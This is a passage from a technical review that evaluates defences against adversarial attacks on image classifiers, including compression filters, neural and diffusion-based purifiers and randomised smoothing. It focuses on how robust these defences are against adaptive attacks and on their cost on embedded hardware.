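| Filter | No attack | Attack without the filter | Identity | Imitation | Filter's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
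| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 57.6% | 27.2% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 32.2% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 33.6% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 50.8% | 26.6% | 23.9% |

With JPEG compression, accuracy was 60.8% when the attacker ignored the filter and 0.2% when the attacker used an approximation of it. Costa and Pinto tested feature squeezing against an attacker who ignored it. The JPEG test used much larger networks and images than theirs, but this method of bypassing the filter does not depend on network size. Feature squeezing would probably lose most of its benefit against an attacker who approximated it, although some might remain if the attack budget were small.

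Hyperprior shows why one adaptive attack is not enough. Attacking through its own gradient had no effect, leaving accuracy at 78.7%. Replacing that gradient with random numbers made little difference, so the gradient contained no useful information. When the attack used the imitation instead, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

### Does realistic compression help?

A compressor can be designed to keep each restored picture close to the original or to make it look like a real photograph. Räber and colleagues call the second property realism. A realistic compressor may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate a plausible new one. The researchers argue that realism helps because the restored picture has fewer artificial-looking flaws that could confuse the classifier, and because the generated detail can hide the attacker's noise.

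CRDR supports this, since the same compressor can run at different levels of realism. At ε = 8/255, high realism raised accuracy under the strongest ten-step attack from 8.6% to 21.2%. Accuracy before the attack was also higher with high realism, but a larger share of it remained under attack.

However, ten steps were too few to measure robustness well. In a separate test on 5,000 pictures, the researchers increased the number of steps:

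| PGD steps | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 | High realism, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 19.2% |

Realism still helped after 400 steps, but the high-realism version had lost about three quarters of its accuracy at 8/255, and accuracy was still falling.

Räber and colleagues maintain that gradient masking does not explain the rest. One argument is that accuracy drops close to zero at a larger budget, so the attack must be working. That rules out a completely broken attack, but an attack can succeed with a large budget and still miss adversarial examples within a small one. Their better evidence is that the loss surface around an image was no more jagged with high realism than with low realism. But both surfaces were about six times as jagged as the bare classifier's, so some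 masking is likely in both.

An earlier paper with the same first author as *Keep It Real* reported promising results from compressing a picture several times in a row. *Keep It Real* attributes most of that apparent robustness to masking.

Learned compression is also slow. On a set of 100 pictures, CRDR took 1.5 seconds and the ResNet classifier took 0.5 seconds, so adding the filter quadrupled the total time. A filter that takes three times as long as a ResNet is too slow for a microcontroller.

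The researchers also placed CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers that were already robust, and it lowered accuracy in every case. This is a reason for caution about Costa and Pinto's suggestion to add feature squeezing to an adversarially trained network, because a filter the network never saw in training may do more harm than good.

### Compression before the attack

A filter can only remove changes that are already in the picture when it runs. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, studied attacks made after the picture has been compressed. This could happen when a messaging service or a hospital archive stores a picture as a JPEG and someone edits it afterwards.

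In one study, JPEG compression made the FGSM attack more damaging. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 under attack had 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on those compressed first. The researchers' explanation is that compression discards information and moves pictures closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change is enough to cross it.

The evidence for this is weak. Evans and colleagues describe the attack budgets as identical, but their default settings list ε = 0.01 for FGSM alone and 0.02 for FGSM after JPEG, and the 23.4% comes from a run at 0.03. Some of the extra loss may also come from JPEG itself, because a network not trained on compressed images usually makes more errors on them even without an attack. With PGD on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 0.00% accuracy with or without JPEG compression before the attack, so that test could not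 show any amplification.

Evans and colleagues also present a proof based on Lipschitz constants, but its inequality is reversed. Such constants give a minimum safe distance around each picture, but they state it as a maximum. JPEG has no finite Lipschitz constant anyway, because its rounding makes the output jump.

Even if compression does not amplify attacks, a filter should still run immediately before the network, on the same chip if possible, because JPEG compression in the camera does not protect against somebody who edits the file later.

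### Noise and repeated filtering

A filter is likely to work better if the network is trained on filtered images. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed the result repeatedly, both in training and in use.

Their smoothing method, the bilateral filter, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour j for pixel i is

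w = exp( −(distance between i and j)² / 2σₛ² ) · exp( −(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 2σᵣ² )

The first factor gives more weight to nearby pixels, and the second to pixels of similar brightness. Suppose σᵣ is 10 brightness steps and the pixel has the value 100. For a neighbour with the value 103, the second factor is about 0.96, so the two values blend. For a neighbour with the value 200 on the other side of an edge, the second factor is practically zero, so the edge stays sharp.

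Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filtering protect against different arrangements of adversarial examples. Noise moves the altered picture in a random direction. This will probably push it out of the adversarial region if that region is a thin thread, but probably not if it is a large ball. A filter pulls the altered picture back towards the original, which works only if the adversarial examples lie far from the original. To beat both defences, an attacker needs a region of adversarial examples that is thick and close to the original.

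They tested each part on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a fairly compact network, at ε of about 8/255. The last column gives the results of an attack designed for random defences, which averages the gradient over many random draws so that the noise cancels out:

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary L∞ attack | Attack that averages over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
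| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter alone gave almost no protection, even though the network had trained with it. Combining the filter with random noise gave more protection than the sum of their separate effects, but an attack that averaged over the noise cut the combination's accuracy by about half. The noise evidently made the ordinary attack less effective without removing all the adversarial examples that attack missed.

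The same happened when the researchers added adversarial training. A 28-layer wide residual network had 58.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without the filter and 67.2% with it. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, accuracy with the filter was 62.4%, only about four points higher than without it. This is still a useful improvement, and the filter lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by just 1.1 points. Stalder and colleagues trained the network and filter together, whereas Räber and colleagues put a filter in front of finished networks, which may explain why Stalder and colleagues' combination helped.

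They report matching competing models' accuracy with roughly two to eight times less total computation. Most of that saving applies to large networks and long adversarial training runs, and their best model has 82 layers.

They also call the filter's overhead negligible, but that depends on the size of the network. The filter runs 50 to 100 times on each picture. With a 3-by-3 window and five operations per neighbour, 50 passes over a CIFAR-10 picture would take about 7 million operations. That is insignificant for a wide residual network, which needs hundreds of millions of multiplications, but it is more than half of what Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 network needs. The exponentials in the filter's weights would also be slow to compute on a chip without a floating-point unit, unless the developer stored them in a table. They did not test the method on an int8 network.

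### Filters on thyroid ultrasound

Medical images can be harder to filter because noise and useful signal look alike. Ultrasound images, for example, are full of speckle, a grainy pattern that also carries information about the tissue. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested three input defences on a network that outlines thyroid nodules, which are lumps that can be cancerous.

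They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the network's outline A with a radiologist's outline B:

Dice = 2 · (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The network was a standard U-Net, which reduces an image to coarse features and then builds the outline from them. It ran in floating point, so the study provides no evidence about int8 networks.

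Both main attacks used up to 500 queries per picture and saw only the network's outline, although they also used the radiologist's outline to measure progress, which a real attacker might not have. The speckle attack added grainy noise near the edge of the nodule. The frequency attack altered patterns of medium fineness across the whole picture, where most tissue texture lies. The average Dice scores on 31 test nodules were:

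| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and 3-by-3 median | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Average of five randomly rescaled and blurred copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of five randomly altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The simplest filter did best against the speckle attack, recovering about 36% of the lost score. No defence produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive, because with only 31 nodules the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those they observed. A third attack, which changed single pixels, lowered the score by only 0.01, so the defences had almost nothing to recover.

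The filter seems to make the network draw larger outlines whether or not there is an attack, which may explain its apparent benefit against the frequency attack. Under that attack, it raised recall, the share of the nodule inside the network's outline, from 0.68 to 0.75, but lowered precision, the share of the outline that lies on the nodule, from 0.71 to 0.67. On unaltered pictures, recall similarly rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Against the speckle attack, recall rose by 0.14 and precision also rose slightly, so the filter probably undid some of that attack's damage.

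As with feature squeezing, the attacker did not adapt to the defences. Dietrich and McShannon consider this realistic because a hospital might add a filter without telling anyone. But both attacks use only the outlines that the system returns, so an attacker who queried the protected system would be searching for changes that survive the filter, even without knowing it was there.

The blur and median filter needs one run of the network per picture, whereas the other two defences need five. On a handheld scanner, five runs would cut the number of pictures analysed per second to about a fifth, and those two defences also help slightly less against the speckle attack.

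## Neural denoisers on phones and embedded processors

A neural denoiser is a network that cleans each picture before it reaches the classifier. It learns from examples how to undo adversarial perturbations, whereas a simple filter applies the same fixed rule to every picture. It can restore nearly all the accuracy lost to an attack when the attackers do not account for the denoiser, but it may need more computation than the classifier it protects. One leading design failed completely when attackers did account for it. Denoisers based on diffusion models keep some accuracy under such attacks, but most are far slower.

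### How a denoiser learns

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made 210,000 altered pictures from 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They used FGSM and an iterative version of it, with three classifiers and perturbation limits of 1 to 16 brightness steps. Their denoiser is a U-Net that predicts the perturbation in an altered picture and subtracts it, leaving a cleaned picture x̂ that should resemble the original x.

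The obvious way to train such a network is to penalise the remaining difference between pixels:

pixel loss = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

Denoising the pictures before classifying them worked badly. At a budget of 16 steps, the denoiser removed about 62% of the average pixel error, but the classifier was only 13.8% accurate on the cleaned pictures, compared with 14.4% on the uncleaned ones. The small remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, the same error amplification that Lin and colleagues later studied in quantised networks.

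Liao and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels:

guided loss = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here f(x) is the list of class scores that the classifier gives to x. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original picture through the classifier and record the scores.
2. Run the altered picture through the denoiser and then through the same classifier.
3. Add up the differences between the two sets of scores.
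4. Pass the gradient back through the classifier, but adjust only the denoiser's weights.

The table gives the accuracy of the classifier, Inception-V3, with each denoiser. The attackers used either a set of networks that included Inception-V3 or a different network, Inception-V4.

| Training loss | No attack | Inception-V3, ε = 4 | Inception-V3, ε = 16 | Inception-V4, ε = 4 | Inception-V4, ε = 16 |
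|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Guided loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The guided denoiser also protected a ResNet classifier that was not used in its training. Accuracy at ε = 4 was 75.8%, close to the 76.1% from a denoiser trained for that ResNet. A manufacturer could therefore place the guided denoiser in front of a finished classifier without retraining either network.

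The guided denoiser's output images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes some of the adversarial perturbation and adds another that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

None of these attacks took the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues call some of them white-box, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" is the correct term. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied ordinary PGD to the denoiser and classifier together. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients and no randomness. At ε = 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier give any chosen label.

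### Why a smaller classifier does not make the denoiser cheaper

The number of multiplications in an ordinary convolutional layer is

k² · c_in · c_out · w · h

where k is the width of the filter, c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels, and w and h are the width and height of the layer's output. None of these depends on the classifier that comes afterwards. A classifier can shrink the picture early and keep only what it needs to choose a label, but a denoiser has to return a whole picture at the original size. Replacing a large classifier with a compact one, or converting it to 8 bits, leaves the denoiser's work unchanged.

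Kim and Joo (2022), in *Time-Constrained Adversarial Defense in IoT Edge Devices through Kernel Tensor Decomposition*, measured this on two of Nvidia's embedded GPU boards. They used the denoiser of Liao and colleagues and timed each network on a single picture:

| Network | Jetson AGX Xavier | Jetson TX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 160.7 ms | 246.4 ms |
| VGG-16 | 50.4 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Inception-V3 | 86.3 ms | 103.9 ms |
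| ResNet-152 | 157.7 ms | 198.6 ms |

The denoiser and Inception-V3 together took about 247 ms on the Xavier and 350 ms on the TX2. On the Xavier, the denoiser accounted for half the total time with ResNet-152, 65% with Inception-V3 and 76% with VGG-16. The denoiser alone would limit the Xavier to about six pictures a second.

### eDenoizer

In 2022, Kim and Joo tried to make this denoiser fast enough for embedded devices. Their system, eDenoizer, reduces the computation in some of the denoiser's layers and schedules the denoiser and classifier to overlap.

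To reduce the work, they used Tucker decomposition, which replaces one large convolution with three smaller ones. The first combines the input channels into fewer channels, the second applies the 3-by-3 filters to those, and the third expands the result to the original number of output channels. One of the denoiser's layers has 512 input channels, 256 output channels and an output of 38 by 38 positions:

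original: 3 · 3 · 512 · 256 · 38 · 38 ≈ 1,703 million

The three replacements use 152 and 131 channels in between:

- reduce: 512 · 152 · 38 · 38 ≈ 112 million
- filter: 3 · 3 · 152 · 131 · 38 · 38 ≈ 259 million
- expand: 131 · 256 · 38 · 38 ≈ 48 million

The new total is about 420 million, a reduction of 75%. But the denoiser as a whole needs only about 25% fewer operations, because Kim and Joo decomposed just four layers, which together accounted for about 40% of the original operations.

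The decomposed layer still needs a lot of computation by the standards of compact models. MobileNetV3, the smallest of the malaria classifiers, needs about 0.058 billion operations to process a whole image. The original layer alone needs about 29 times as many, and the decomposed version about 7 times as many. Part of the difference comes from image size, since Inception-V3 normally takes 299 by 299 pixel images and MobileNetV3 took 224 by 224. At the smaller size, the ratios would be about 16 and 4 for this one layer, and the denoiser has many layers.

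When Kim and Joo applied the same technique to the classifiers, VGG-16 and RegNet became up to 21.6% faster, but Inception-V3 and ResNet-152 became slower. Those two already use small convolutions to reduce the number of channels, so the extra layers added more work than they saved. Many compact networks are built in a similar way and would probably gain little.

### Running the denoiser and classifier together

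An embedded GPU normally processes jobs in the order they arrive, so a denoiser may have to wait for a less important network to finish. eDenoizer divides each network into small jobs, usually one or a few layers each, and sends the most urgent job to the GPU first. It also lets the denoiser start on the next picture while the classifier processes the previous one.

With only the denoiser and Inception-V3 running on the Xavier, these changes together cut the average time per picture by 51.72%. Scheduling alone cut it by 41.3%, and decomposition by about 17%. With four other networks competing for the GPU, the combined saving was 48.36%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the hardware better rather than from a smaller denoiser. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch, whereas Kim and Joo wrote their scheduler in C++, so some of the gain may come from avoiding Python's overhead.

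The largest saving would cut the original 247 ms per picture to about 119 ms. The denoiser alone would take almost exactly that long after a 25% cut in its time, which suggests that the classifier's work overlapped fully with the denoiser's. However, each picture must still pass through the denoiser and then the classifier, so the delay for a single picture may have fallen by less than the average.

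The smaller denoiser was almost as accurate as the original and used 35 megabytes of memory instead of 43. At ε = 4, switching to it lowered accuracy from 72.37% to 70.59% on adversarial images made with the protected classifier, and from 74.86% to 74.45% on those made with another network.

These attacks again did not account for the denoiser. Four years earlier, Athalye and Carlini had reduced the same design's accuracy to 0% at the same budget, yet Kim and Joo describe it as highly effective against white-box attacks. Decomposition makes the denoiser faster but leaves the gradients intact, so the same attack would almost certainly defeat eDenoizer.

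### What the delay means for a car

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would travel 3.4 metres in the 247 ms that the original denoiser and Inception-V3 needed. On the slower TX2, it would travel 4.9 metres, and even at 119 ms it would travel 1.7 metres. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes a new picture every 33 ms, during which the car moves only 0.46 metres.

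The 3.4 metres the car travels during the 247 ms delay are probably acceptable for reading a speed-limit sign, because the sign is in view for much longer. The delay is more serious for lane keeping, or for braking when a pedestrian steps out, because it adds to the stopping distance. The camera would also take about seven pictures in that time, so the system would have to skip most of them or fall steadily further behind. Inception-V3 alone takes 86 ms on the Xavier, so the system could not keep up with the camera even without the denoiser.

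### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. They learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses this ability to clean pictures. It first mixes the input with random noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

Here n is random noise, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture is kept. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and fills in plausible detail. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the features that the classifier uses.

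These steps take a long time. *DRIFT* (2025) measured 5.5 to 17.1 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure, depending on the amount of noise, and about 7 gigabytes of GPU memory. A car at 50 km/h would travel at least 76 metres before the classifier received the picture. *DRIFT*'s own defence, which uses filters rather than diffusion, took 0.4 ms and 0.03 gigabytes in the same comparison. That would suit a small device much better, if the defence remains robust against other researchers' attacks.

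DiffPure's robustness was hard to measure because computing an exact gradient for an attack requires backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Early tests used approximate gradients, which *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) notes made DiffPure look more robust than it was. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) also questioned whether the commonly used attacks were the most effective. *ADBM* (2024) ran PGD with full gradients, averaged over many random draws, and measured DiffPure's robustness at 41% to 46%.

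This is still much better than 0%, but the remaining robustness may come mainly from the purifier's randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers they will use. The results suggest that these purifiers resist attacks largely because they are unpredictable, and that they are poor at removing the perturbation. A device that relies on such a defence therefore needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict.

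DiffBreak, a newer attack, changes broad patterns in the picture instead of fine ones, which makes the changes hard for denoisers to distinguish from real content. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks to a person instead of how much each pixel changes, so this result is not directly comparable with the 41% to 46% under PGD.

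Strong attacks on these defences also need a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 data-centre GPUs for two days to attack a purifier with only nine denoising steps, starting from 64 pictures. With so few pictures, a measured accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about six points. A small manufacturer might find a diffusion purifier easier to install than to test properly.

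### LightPure

Khalili and colleagues designed LightPure as a purifier for robots, drones and cars. It adds noise once and removes it with a single run of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 23 brightness steps, almost three times the standard attack budget of eight.

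In training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish noisy versions of real pictures from noisy versions of the generator's output, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator mistakes for real pictures. An extra term in the loss rewards similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. In an early version, which was less than half as robust as the later one, the researchers added noise only once in training, and the generator learned to copy its input, including the perturbation. They prevented this by adding noise in two stages and comparing noisy pictures with each other.

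LightPure takes about 200 ms per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded GPU board with 8 gigabytes of memory. Khalili and colleagues report that this is up to ten times faster than DiffPure on the same board. The test images were tiny, mostly 32 by 32 pixels. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one. The processing time would probably grow by a smaller factor, because small images leave much of a GPU idle, but it could still reach several seconds.

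The purifier is also far larger than the classifiers it protects:

| Network | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| LightPure purifier | 45.6 million | 174 MB |
| ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 | 0.86 million | 3.3 MB |
| ResNet-20 for German road signs | 0.27 million | 1.04 MB |

The purifier has about 53 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier and 167 times as many as the road-sign classifier. Khalili and colleagues point out that its 174 megabytes take up only 2% of the board's memory. This is a fair argument for an embedded GPU or a recent phone, but the purifier is too large for a microcontroller, since it would take up about 46 megabytes even if stored in 8 bits.

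Khalili and colleagues measured time and memory but not energy. At the board's 15-watt power setting, a 200 ms run would use at most about 3 joules. Running continuously at that power would drain a typical phone battery of about 15 watt-hours in an hour, although a phone's chip might use less power.

The attacks on LightPure were better designed than those on eDenoizer. The white-box attack used full gradients through both the purifier and the classifier, averaged over 20 random draws. LightPure did better than DiffPure under this attack, but both lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on road signs. LightPure's headline figure of more than 80% average accuracy comes from a weaker attack computed with a different classifier.

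Khalili and colleagues consider the weaker attack more realistic, because a white-box attacker would need physical access to the device. Physical access is not much of an obstacle for a product on sale, since anyone can buy a unit.

With LightPure, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on road signs. Combining it with an adversarially trained classifier made the system slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. A developer also has to train a new purifier for each kind of image and find a suitable noise level, whereas DiffPure can use an existing diffusion model.

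### Purifiers that need only one or a few steps

Other researchers have shortened the diffusion process. They use a consistency model, a network trained to go from a noisy picture almost directly to the clean one, and include adversarial perturbations in its training.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) reduces diffusion purification to a single step. The method extracts the edges from the input picture and uses them to guide the network, so the cleaned picture keeps its shapes. The paper reports 74.19% accuracy under attack on ImageNet and a time of 0.1 seconds per picture, about 100 times faster than earlier diffusion purifiers. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) uses a similar approach that takes about 0.2 seconds. It reports 94.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 58.4% under L∞ attacks, compared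 with 42.2% for DiffPure.

A one-step purifier can still be a large network. Both purifiers adapt latent diffusion models, which compress the picture, clean the compressed version and expand it again. Such models typically have hundreds of millions of parameters, so even in 8 bits they would take up hundreds of megabytes. Researchers in this field also often measure speed on hardware that no phone can match. *NADD* (2026), for instance, compares purifiers on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A purifier that takes 0.1 seconds in a research paper may therefore take seconds on a phone.

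A shorter process is also easier to attack. Long chains of steps hinder attacks because they use a lot of memory and make gradients vanish or explode, two of the problems that *DiffAttack* (2023) tried to solve. With a single step, an attacker can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. High accuracy under attack is therefore more convincing if the test used that gradient and averaged it over the purifier's random noise.

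### Pixel Defend and the limits of a microcontroller

These purifiers are too large for a microcontroller, and so is even a much smaller one. *PixelDefend* (2017) introduced a denoiser built on PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The denoiser changes each pixel value in turn to the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. The idea is that adversarial pictures are improbable, so a more probable picture nearby is likely to be clean.

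The PixelCNN that Costa and Pinto tested has more than 2 million parameters, which take up about 2 megabytes at 8 bits each, but their microcontroller board has only half a megabyte of Flash. Even with enough memory, speed would be a problem, because the denoiser has to predict all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture in order, and each prediction depends on earlier ones. Costa and Pinto could not test the PixelCNN on their other two tasks because their own hardware could not handle the larger pictures.

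The extra computation also adds little protection, since even feature squeezing usually did better. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% with an attack that took the denoiser into account. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no second network. The device makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. This takes little extra memory because the same classifier runs repeatedly, and using a smaller classifier reduces the total computation.

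It also provides a guarantee. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the result:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula makes no assumptions about the classifier's internals, so it applies directly to an int8 network, with no need to prove anything about a float32 version that is never deployed.

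Running a classifier 100 times on each picture is slow. The 8-bit Swin-Tiny malaria classifier took about 103 ms per picture on a laptop-class processor, so 100 runs would take about 10 seconds. A smear with 1,000 cells would then take nearly three hours instead of two minutes. The microcontroller in *MalariaNet* needed 816 ms per cell, so 100 runs would take 82 seconds.

The guarantee from 100 runs is also weak. If all 100 copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.38. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by the standard 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2, which is about 32 times R. If the attacker changes all values equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about a quarter of a brightness step per value. A thousand matching runs would raise R to about 0.62 but would take 103 seconds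 per cell.
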